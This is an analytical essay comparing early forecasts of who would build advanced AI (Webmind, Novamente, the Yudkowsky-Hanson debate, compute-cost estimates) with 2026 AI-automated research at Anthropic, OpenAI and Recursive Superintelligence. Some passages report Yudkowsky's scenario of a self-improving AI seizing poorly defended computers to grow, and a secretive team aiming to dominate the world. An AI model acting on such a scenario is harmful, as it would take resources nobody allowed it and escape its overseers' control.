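Goertzel had already tried to build a mind with a larger team. He told the story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a week after his company, Webmind, closed on 2 April. He and five co-founders had set out in early 1998 to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". The family of one founder, Lisa Pazer, provided enough seed money for about three months. Because the thinking machine might not be ready by then, they planned to use parts of it in the meantime to read the news and predict the financial markets.

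The Market Predictor did well in early tests but sold much more slowly than expected. The AI was also late. Goertzel had designed it as an academic with no experience of large software projects, and he found that much of the difficulty was plain engineering. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in money from wealthy readers, and a friend's loan kept the company going until a small venture capital firm in Chicago invested. More than once, the money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the payroll cheques had to go out.

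Few of the investors understood what they were buying. One partner in the Chicago firm recommended Webmind to others as a "cocktail party investment". If it worked, he said, they would be incredibly rich, and if it failed, they could at least say they had been in on an interesting swindle. In early 1999, during the internet boom, Goertzel and his colleagues tried to persuade their venture capital investors to put in less money than they wanted to. Two years later the markets had crashed, and nobody would fund the unfinished AI.

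According to *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002), the AI team had at most 45 scientists, developers and testers over three years. That is at most 135 person-years, far more than SIAI could pay for. The team produced an unfinished AI engine, a market predictor and many lessons.

Goertzel concluded that the team had been too big. In February 2002 he asked the SL4 list for people to join its successor, Novamente, which he described as a seed AI that, once complete, could start a hard takeoff. The project had eight people, with two in Albuquerque, one in New York and the rest in Brazil. They had a 300-page unpublished manuscript of the mathematical design and had written about 20% of the program. So far the program could do some interesting data mining but not much that looked like general intelligence. Goertzel thought the existing team would need three to five years to finish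 implementing and testing the system, and that another five to ten excellent people might cut that to one or two.

Goertzel could not pay new members. They would get shares in a company that was making no significant profit, and would be first in line for salaries if funding came. The existing members split their time between the AI and data-mining products because, as he put it, "we also need to eat during the pre-Singularity period". Anyone with only five hours a week to spare would probably be no use, but someone with ten to fifteen might be. Applicants would sign a nondisclosure agreement and then read for about two months. Several people had tried to join in the previous year, and one had "partly succeeded".

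The longest of Goertzel's estimates ran out in February 2007, and Novamente had not started a takeoff. This failure is clearer than most in the archives because he gave a headcount, a percentage complete and a date, and he deserves some credit for being that specific. He also wrote that nobody outside the project knew enough to assess the design, and that only its success or failure would settle whether he was on the right track.

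He named Yudkowsky, Voss and Shane Legg as others on the list who were heading in roughly the same direction, and thought Novamente was considerably further along than any of them. Of the four, only Legg went on to found a company that is a leading AI company in 2026, DeepMind, which belongs to Google.

Goertzel was closer to right about secrecy. He kept the code closed because he thought open source would make business investors nervous, and because his team didn't have time to manage volunteers. Yudkowsky had seen the same conflict between attracting investors and attracting volunteers, and had chosen the volunteers. The leading developers of 2026 kept their code closed, as Goertzel had, and investors funded them.

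Webmind ran out of money, and Novamente and SIAI never had much, so one could argue that none of them was a fair test of what a small team can do. I think the lack of money is part of the result. All three had to pay for years of work on something that would be worth little until it was nearly finished, and Webmind tried to support itself by selling by-products and failed. Modern language models are useful enough to sell long before they can do everything a person can. Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from such models.

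### AI research by AI in 2026

The self-improvement loop has begun to appear, and the clearest evidence comes from inside the richest companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but errors in the ratings are less likely to explain such a large rise in six months.

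OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

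Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The volume of work is also a poor measure of progress, since three days of mediocre experiments may be worth less than an hour of thought. OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, is more informative because it includes failures. Without help, the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs and 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users.

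Outside checks are still scarce. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 leading models worked alone on speeding up the training of a small language model. Each run used eight Nvidia H200 chips and lasted up to eight days. Prime Intellect believed this was the first public experiment of its kind at this scale. It also said the field still lacked convincing evaluations of autonomous research, even as claims of recursive self-improvement became more common.

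None of this is a hard takeoff by Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, because it still depends on significant human input. People at OpenAI and Anthropic choose the problems, supervise the agents and do the work on which the agents fail. But that input is shrinking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a roughly 60% chance that a system able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, went further. It gave a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

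The forecasters who expected AI to improve AI were right about something important that most researchers of their time ignored, but they were wrong about where it would happen. A seed AI was supposed to read its own source code, understand it and write something better, which a clever enough program might do on one computer. A modern language model has short source code, and nearly all its ability is in billions of parameters set by training. Nobody can yet read those parameters well enough to improve them by hand. To build a better successor, an AI has to propose a change to the data, the network or the training method, train a model with it, measure the result and try again, using compute for each trial.

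By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000, according to Gear Live's account of the company's figures. In its November report, OpenAI put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Yudkowsky had planned to keep his project alive for three years on $300,000. At $2,400 a day, one researcher would use up that amount in 125 working days, not counting the cost of training any models.

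An AI might still discover a way to learn with far less computing power. A smaller project could then, in principle, run the self-improvement loop, and the small-team forecast would be much more plausible. But the researchers and AI agents most likely to find such a method first are those who can already run the most experiments, and they are at large companies.

### Recursive Superintelligence

UberTool Corp now has real counterparts. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report, reports that startups working on self-improving AI raised more than $3 billion in six months. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in seed funding for Ineffable Intelligence. Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded, raised $1 billion. Huxiu found that no company had yet built an AI that could run the full cycle of self-improvement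 on its own.

Recursive Superintelligence is the most relevant of these startups to the old forecast, because it is both small and open about its aim. It came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, a valuation of $4.65 billion, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Richard Socher, was formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), Socher made a pitch similar to Goertzel's, describing a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make almost all of humanity's future inventions.

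The first public results were much smaller. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* lists three benchmarks on which its automated system beat the previous record. The first measures how fast a small language model can be trained to a fixed standard, and Recursive cut the time by just under 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. On the second, which allows a small, fixed amount of compute, its system reached the same model quality 1.3 times as fast. On the third, which measures how close code for AI chips comes to the hardware's limits, it closed 18% of the remaining gap. People had been competing on the speed record for two years, so a gain of 2.2 seconds is respectable. It is also what one would expect from a search nearing the limit of what the task allows, which was Hanson's point about storms.

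In October Recursive released its first model, Flint, which writes code and can run on a laptop. Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each chunk of text, which keeps it fast. A small team and its agents built it from scratch in under four months. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part, from the training data to the code that runs the finished model. The Eureka Machine started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and searched for a faster arrangement. It also compressed the model's output layer to 4 bits per number, which the company describes as going "against common practice" (Constantin 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). On tests of coding by agents, Flint beat the other models of its type with fewer than 50 billion parameters.

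This is good evidence that AI can now do much of the work for which a developer once needed a large staff. Neither Webmind, with 45 people, nor Novamente, with eight, had comparable help from AI. But Flint is a small model competing with other small models, and Recursive advises users to break complex tasks into pieces and give explicit instructions, since Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models. The self-improvement loop is also incomplete. The Eureka Machine improved Flint, but Recursive says it is still trying to build a research process that gets better with each model it produces.

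Recursive is small only in its number of employees. In July it agreed to spend $410 million over several years on Amazon's cloud computing (Amazon, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, 2026). That is nearly two-thirds of what it had raised in May, or about $14 million for each of its 30 employees. Amazon's head of startups said self-improving AI creates a "compounding demand for compute", because every round of research leads to the next experiment. He was selling compute, but he seems to be right, judging by OpenAI's bills. Recursive's founders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other large companies, and its investors include Google's venture capital arm and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

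If Recursive overtook the three leaders, the small-team forecast would be right about the number of researchers but wrong about the cost. A couple of dozen people with several hundred million dollars is close to what Yudkowsky planned for the later stages of his first plan, which he declared obsolete in 2000.

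## Ideas, hardware and money: what the forecasters thought AI would cost

Someone who expected in 2005 that a small team would build AI would have found Recursive's headcount much easier to accept than its computing bill. The forecasters disagreed about which input to AI was scarce, and this largely determined who they expected to build it. If AI lacked a few deep ideas, a few clever people might find them. If it lacked processing power, whoever could buy the biggest computer would have the advantage. If it lacked a vast stock of knowledge and thousands of small improvements, it would take a whole industry to supply them.

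### Ten insights and a desktop computer

Yudkowsky thought that ideas were scarce and hardware was plentiful. In a 2011 live debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, he estimated how many ideas were still missing. He based the estimate on reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science to see what people already understood about the mind, and he used Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight. He thought AI needed "probably about ten more insights" of that size (page 445 of the published Hanson-Yudkowsky debate). He ruled out one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. He admitted that this was more an intuition than a measurement.

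He did argue that the number must be small. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he thought at least 90% of that was junk. The rest has to describe the whole body, so he reasoned that the brain's design must be fairly short (page 444). Hanson replied that a program in a basement would need a whole series of powerful discoveries to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it needed "one or two" (page 450). Perhaps he meant that ten insights would produce a mind and one or two would put it ahead of its rivals, but he didn't say so.

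Yudkowsky's estimate of the hardware was bolder. In a December 2008 comment (page 257), he suspected that a desktop computer of the time, and maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it. His reasons were that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly and that neurons are slow. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, while a 2-gigahertz processor runs through cycles 20 million times as fast. Anything the brain does in a second therefore has to take fewer than about a hundred steps in sequence. He suspected that the brain's billions of neurons working in parallel mostly make up for this slowness, and that a well-designed program would not need so many (page 266).

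He still thought more hardware mattered, but only once the design was good. He wrote on page 262 that Cyc would not worry him even if it ran on a Moon-sized machine. But an AI that was already improving itself could take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent some, and speed up enormously. The builders would therefore need very little money, because the program would find the expensive hardware for itself.

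### Copying the brain's numbers

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, then projected the long fall in the price of computing forward to find when a machine that powerful would become affordable. According to Yudkowsky (page 256), Moravec calculated in 1988 how powerful computers would be in 2008, was more or less right, and judged that supercomputers would by then match a human brain. Kurzweil extended his graphs well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times human brainpower (page 21).

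This method is better suited to predicting when AI will be built than who will build it. At first, computing power equal to a brain's costs as much as a supercomputer, so only a rich organisation can afford it, but some years later the price has fallen enough that nearly anybody can.

Yudkowsky had once argued this way too, but gave it up when he realised that the hardware you need depends on "how smart you were" (page 19). The brain's figure is the hardware that one particular design needs, and a better design might need far less. The objection is sound, but it doesn't give us a lower estimate. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that, given the sad state of AI theory, nobody had any evidence against Moravec's estimate.

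### Hanson's better city

Hanson doubted that a few deep ideas would be enough. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart understood where computing was going long before most people, and he planned to use each new tool to build better ones. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users (page 10).

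At Jane Street, Hanson compared a mind to New York. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, with the roads and subways in the right places, but hardly anyone would move there (page 446). New York is valuable because many people are already there doing many particular things. In the same way, he thought, a mind is powerful mainly because of what it knows.

After the debate, he wrote that most AI successes come "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more ..." (p. 497). That remark has held up best. He gave no price, and he thought new architecture deserved little credit.

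| Forecaster | Scarce input | Hardware for a human-level mind | Builder this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | About ten insights | A desktop of 2008, perhaps of 1996 | A few very good programmers |
| Moravec and Kurzweil | Processing power equal to a brain's | A supercomputer of about 2008, then ever cheaper machines | Rich organisations at first, later almost anyone |
| Hanson | Knowledge and many small improvements, with cheaper hardware to exploit them | No figure | An industry |

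### A petaflop for $5–20 million

In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong estimated what it would cost a small team to build advanced AI. Like Yudkowsky, the commenter argued from the size of the genome that a brain-like learning program must be fairly simple, so a small group could work one out from published research. The group could run it on a one-petaflop cluster of ordinary graphics chips (10^15 arithmetic operations a second). Chips at the time delivered about 2 billion operations a second per dollar, so the chips alone would cost $500,000. The commenter multiplied that by ten to forty to cover everything else, which gave $5–20 million. A small group with one wealthy backer could raise that much. Yudkowsky's first plan had budgeted a similar amount, about $10 million, for its middle stage.

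A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the cluster could do

10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^22 operations a year.

Now suppose the group wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing and AI, dates the first model above that level to February 2025. The petaflop cluster would need

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^22) ≈ 3,000 years.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The cluster would need about 16,000 years to do that many, and one 2-gigahertz processor doing one operation per tick would need about 8 billion years. To finish in three months, the group would need about 64,000 clusters, which would cost between $320 billion and $1.3 trillion at the commenter's prices.

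Developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders must estimate them. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Even if the figure for Grok 4 were ten times too high, the cluster would still need 1,600 years to perform that many operations.

The commenter's mistake was to price running a mind and leave out training it. With today's language models the difference is easy to calculate. A model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*N* operations for each token (a chunk of text) that it reads or writes. Training needs roughly 6*N* operations for each token in the training data, so a run over *D* tokens takes

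C ≈ 6ND operations.

The petaflop cluster could in principle run a model with 100 billion parameters at 5,000 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks. Training that model on 10 trillion tokens of text would take the same cluster about 190 years.

So the forecast price of running a mind may have been about right, and the actual price has since fallen, as Moravec and Kurzweil expected. A single Nvidia H100 chip reaches about a petaflop at the low precision that AI uses, and AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A keen hobbyist can now own the machine that the commenter priced at $5–20 million and run a capable open-weights model on it, but can't use it to train a rival to Claude.

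The forecasters knew that a mind has to learn. Voss wanted people to teach his system more than program it, and Yudkowsky expected the later stages of his project to look like teaching. They seem to have assumed that a good design would need about as much computation to learn as a child does. If a brain runs at a petaflop, twenty years of growing up take about 6 × 10^23 operations. Grok 4's training took roughly 800 times as many, so an estimate that included training but was based on a person would still have been far too low.

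One reader of the 2010 comment pointed out that something with a short description can still take a great deal of computation, and gave the example of a mathematical function that can be defined in a few lines but that no computer could evaluate beyond the first few values. The original commenter admitted having underestimated the processing power needed. Another reader thought that small groups would very probably lose to larger ones with good funding, fast machines and plenty of training data. This reader expected machine intelligence to begin in huge server farms, which would have the necessary power five to ten years before desktops did. That forecast was right about resources and much closer to what happened than anything Yudkowsky wrote on the subject, though it is weak evidence of foresight, because a search through enough comment threads will turn up someone who was right.

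Another participant in the thread inadvertently showed why sensible people discounted hardware. As a postgraduate, this person had received a grant to write a factory-scheduling program on a supercomputer. They used every cycle available, but believed they could have produced practically the same paper with an old 286 PC. Extra computing power did little for many methods of the 2000s, so researchers who used those methods had no reason to expect that it would soon matter so much.

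Training one model is only part of the cost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers also use a great deal of computing power on experiments to find out which training recipe works before they commit to a long run. Spending on hardware can't fully replace the ideas that come from such experiments. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked the other companies' improvements in method.

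### What the progress since 2012 cost

The present era of AI began with a small team. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a program that recognises objects in photographs, in a competition and won by a wide margin. They had trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for gamers. Neural networks of this general kind dated from the 1980s. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that the decision to write the code for graphics chips mattered most, because it allowed a much larger network. AlexNet was an old method run on cheaper hardware, as Hanson had said, but at that point three clever people with ordinary computers could still make such an advance.

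AI did not stay cheap. The same review reports that the computing power behind machine-learning runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, a 65,000-fold increase. The reviewer judged that Hanson had won the dispute over hardware, because someone who trusted Yudkowsky would have found those eight years extremely surprising. However, Yudkowsky had written on page 628 of the debate volume that he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms but couldn't rule out that some large agency would develop it on huge amounts of hardware.

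Since 2020, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. The supply of chips is growing more slowly, with the computing power sold each quarter up about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The largest training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for long without taking an ever larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in late 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is less than half the hypothetical $100 billion a year that specialists considered in a 2009 poll.

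Much of this money goes into data centres. According to Epoch AI, one that Anthropic and Amazon share at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion. At full speed, which no real training run achieves, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about eight days.

Better methods also contributed, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of quality and a new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). An earlier estimate put the gain from all algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Compute grew about 10-million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale better methods would account for about 38% of the combined progress.

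Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from the published literature that the rest gave less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

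They found much of the missing gain by changing the size of the models. The Transformer, a network design from 2017, needed about an eighth of the compute of its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gain from switching to Transformers is 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold gain comes from a correction in 2022, when developers learned that their models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. These two changes make up 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale.

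Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky fully anticipated this result. Hanson expected many small improvements and gave architecture little credit, but one change of architecture produced most of the gains. Yudkowsky was right that a couple of insights can matter more than many refinements, but these insights helped people with enormous computers most and would have done little for someone with a desktop. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped builders with a lot of compute more than smaller ones.

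The figures are less certain than they look because the researchers extrapolated a very long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. They also left out improvements in training data because the published estimates were too uncertain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that better data accounts for a large share of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, Hanson deserves more credit for saying that minds need a vast amount of content, and his main mistake was hoping that people could type it in.

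The ideas also cost money to find. Researchers had to train many big models on different amounts of data and compare them to discover that their models were too large. A lone theorist might have guessed this but could not have checked it. Developers have used hardware to gain insight, whereas Yudkowsky treated the two as separate inputs, with hardware abundant and insight scarce.

### Could there be a far cheaper method?

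A defender of Yudkowsky can accept all these numbers and argue that Grok 4's training shows only what it costs to build such a system with current methods. Someone who knew a better method might spend less. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that hardware requirements depend on how smart the designers are. If he was right, the data centres are huge because their designers still don't understand how to build AI with less hardware.

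The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a detailed version of this case in 2025. He regards the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as one learning algorithm repeated many times. Its design fits into a small genome, and people used the same design to invent both farming and rockets. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple method of learning exists, and that nobody has yet worked out what it is. Byrnes doesn't think large language models have it. He thinks they get most of their ability by imitating human text and will never become superintelligent, however much hardware they run on.

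Byrnes guesses that the right method could reach human level on about one gaming graphics card, training included. He expects it to need a thousandth of the training compute that the largest language models used in 2022. The best of those, OpenAI's GPT-4, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so Byrnes's method would take about 2 × 10^22. The petaflop cluster of 2010 could do that in eight months. If Byrnes is right, the LessWrong commenter's budget would have been ample for anyone who knew the right method.

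A small team with a cheap method could still lose, since a large company could copy the method and run it on a million times the hardware. Byrnes answers that the company would have little time to do so. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. Before those results, most people would see the method as an obscure branch of the field.

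He found some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimated that, apart from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction, improvements to the core learning method had made training perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggested that this might break down as follows:

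| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Byrnes used the slow improvement of algorithms to support his case for a revolutionary one. If researchers usually get close to a method's limits soon after they find it, and spend the following years on small gains, then a much better method would also be near its full strength almost at once. He called this weak evidence, and said he had no experience training language models.

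Others read the record differently. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. One estimate is 60-fold a year, though the author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. Such a fall would help small groups follow the leaders cheaply but not overtake them. Some of the saving may also come from learning from the leaders' models.

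Byrnes's case is weakest where he infers that a simple design would be easy to find. Evolution found the brain's design by trying out an immense number of animals, and the shortness of the result is little evidence of how much searching it took. A more practical problem is his graphics card's memory. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes, some 3,000 times the memory of a good gaming card. Byrnes can reply that a computer wouldn't need to store every connection, but then he is relying on an efficient design that nobody has seen.

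To explain why nobody had already found such a valuable method, Byrnes compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stayed open for more than 160 years despite a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Byrnes was right that a great prize can go unclaimed for a very long time, but he had also expected language models to remain research aids, much like a search engine, and one of them helped to prove the hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code, so if a simple argument exists, people have yet to find it. If Byrnes's learning method exists, a language model in a very expensive data centre may well be the first to discover it.

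The clearest test would be to train a system from scratch with about 10^23 operations or fewer and match the leading models over a wide range of work. The developers would have to avoid distillation, because a model that learns from a stronger model's answers benefits from training that someone else paid for. They should also try the method at several sizes. If its advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did, the large companies will gain most from it once they learn of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that such growth can support an argument for or against a runaway improvement in software, depending on one's other assumptions.

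On pages 274 and 275 of the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers with only partial insight pushed an AI up to average human ability, possibly on huge amounts of hardware, while the AI did little to improve itself. He thought this unlikely, but it describes most of the progress up to 2025 well. He also wrote that such an AI should not keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human without coming to understand its own workings and taking off. Developers are now close enough to that level to test this. He expected the first real AI to run on a single 2-gigahertz processor (page 491), which underestimates the resources used by everything built so far. His claim that a desktop could run a human-level mind remains unresolved.

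Byrnes gave his new method roughly 5 to 25 years to arrive, so he could be right as late as 2050. But if large language models reach superintelligence first, its first builders will be the companies that could afford data centres, even if someone later finds a way to do the same thing on a gaming card.

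## A broad industry or one large company

Robin Hanson expected an industry to build AI, but he did not picture three companies that each need data centres worth billions of dollars. He began defending his forecast of shared progress against Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in September 1998 and continued for about fifteen years.

### The one-page test

Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that if half a dozen great insights had produced most of the progress in AI, somebody should be able to write them on one short page. Anyone who understood the page would then be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Nobody could learn AI that way, so Hanson concluded that the field depended on many little insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect.

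Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Singularity* by summarizing general relativity in two sentences and pointing out that they take years to understand. A very large insight can therefore be short to state and still hard to learn. He then summarized five AI ideas and programs in a line or two each. His line for neural networks, "Catch a pattern in a lot of small, trainable elements", still describes the leading models of 2026 fairly well.

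Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, replied that research on neural networks had started in the 1940s and that it was still hard to prove they had helped progress towards AI. That was reasonable in 1998. Yudkowsky wasn't counting on neural networks either. He later recalled telling someone who asked whether he was using them that he was "emphatically not".

Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat had written to discover useful rules of thumb. Eurisko could apply its rules to the rules themselves, and it improved for a while, then stopped improving. Lenat decided that it knew too little, that researchers had already found most of the big ideas, and that the remaining work was to collect a vast number of small pieces of knowledge. He started Cyc to do that. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning persuasive. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat was wrong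 and that Cyc had already failed all its major goals.

Yudkowsky's second argument, which didn't depend on big insights, was that once an AI could program, its improvements would feed back into itself. Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, answered that the world had long had positive feedback. He added that an AI gets faster at trying ideas as it improves, but it will sensibly try the easiest and most promising ones first, so the remaining ideas are harder, which works against acceleration. Yudkowsky wrote that this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. Hanson replied that he had made it in his first comment on Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of the Singularity.

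Hanson asked Yudkowsky what his forecast was based on, if he refused to compare AI with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." In another message that week, Hanson complained that many people in such discussions expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what the change would be or why they expected it.

### UberTool, Engelbart and the value of secrecy

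When Hanson resumed his debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, he used an imaginary company, UberTool, to ask what a lone project would have to achieve. UberTool may sell a few minor patents, but its plan depends on reserving its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart never meant to take over the world, but if such a plan could work, his skilled team should at least have pulled well ahead. The team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

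Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have done it, partly because the tools helped only with the visible part of the work. Most of the labour of writing happens in the writer's head. If Engelbart thought that struggling with a typewriter took up ten times as much of that labour as it really did, he would expect a 20% improvement from a word processor and get 2%.

The other reason was that Engelbart's team produced very little of the technology it used. If a company creates a share *s* of the progress it relies on, and its tools raise its own productivity by *g*, its overall progress speeds up by roughly

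s × g.

In Yudkowsky's example, *s* is 1% and *g* is 50%, so the company gains 0.5%, which he thought would be "easily lost in the noise". The other 99% of its progress still comes from outside at the same speed, and its competitors get that too.

Yudkowsky thought an AI project could escape this limit, because a sufficiently good program would take over the intellectual work that Engelbart had to leave to the outside world. As the program did more of the work, *s* would rise towards 1. Hanson thought that even a brilliant project would still depend on everybody else. Much of the disagreement about local and shared growth is about *s*.

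Hanson's most important reason, among several, was that technologies standardize as they mature. At first a technology appears in a confusing variety of forms, such as steam-powered cars or mail delivered by pneumatic tube. Then people learn what works and settle on a common design. After that, one builder's improvement will usually fit what the others are making, and anyone who sticks to an odd standard misses out on it. At the Jane Street debate, Hanson compared this with programming languages, where the ones with many users improve faster because more people help.

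Companies also lose secrets when employees leave. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts this because it will learn from other companies' former employees in the same way. Hanson asked the audience to imagine a team with thirty insights that its rivals lack, while the rivals have thirty that the team lacks. The team's overall lead might be quite small. A single insight that outweighed everything else would be more dangerous, since one team would have it first.

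Yudkowsky replied that organisations can keep secrets if they are willing to pay for it, as the US National Security Agency does. He said SIAI planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. When an audience member asked whether the team in the basement would release anything before it was ready to take over the world, he said they were "not planning to have any windows in the basement".

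Hanson based his last argument on what he counted as history's three great accelerations, the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their nearest relatives. When farming spread, he estimated, about half the gain went to the first farmers' descendants and half to neighbours who copied them. Edinburgh was early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. The newcomers' relative advantage shrank each time, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become easier to copy. He called the three cases a "useful, if weak" guide.

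Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. When the two debated at Jane Street, the audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Yudkowsky's side led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate. Hanson's led by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson said this probably proved little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

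### Why Yudkowsky expected gains to stay local

Yudkowsky's best reply was that AI programs could not easily share knowledge. In a post of 3 December 2008, he pointed out that nobody writing a new AI program could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. Chess programmers had databases of old games, but each program still had to do its own learning. The designs he had seen at AGI conferences had so little in common that getting two of them to exchange even simple facts would have taken an immense effort.

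He expected the difficulty to persist even between two copies of the same program. If both saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their further thoughts about apples would be "effectively written in a different language". Improvements to the programs would also be hard to share, since changing your own source code is much easier than selling the change to a friend whose mind runs on different code. At Jane Street he compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other, and he concluded that any gains a self-improving AI made would stay within its own project.

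This accurately described AGI research in 2008. Hanson answered that visionaries always go their separate ways, and that companies with products to sell try much harder to be compatible.

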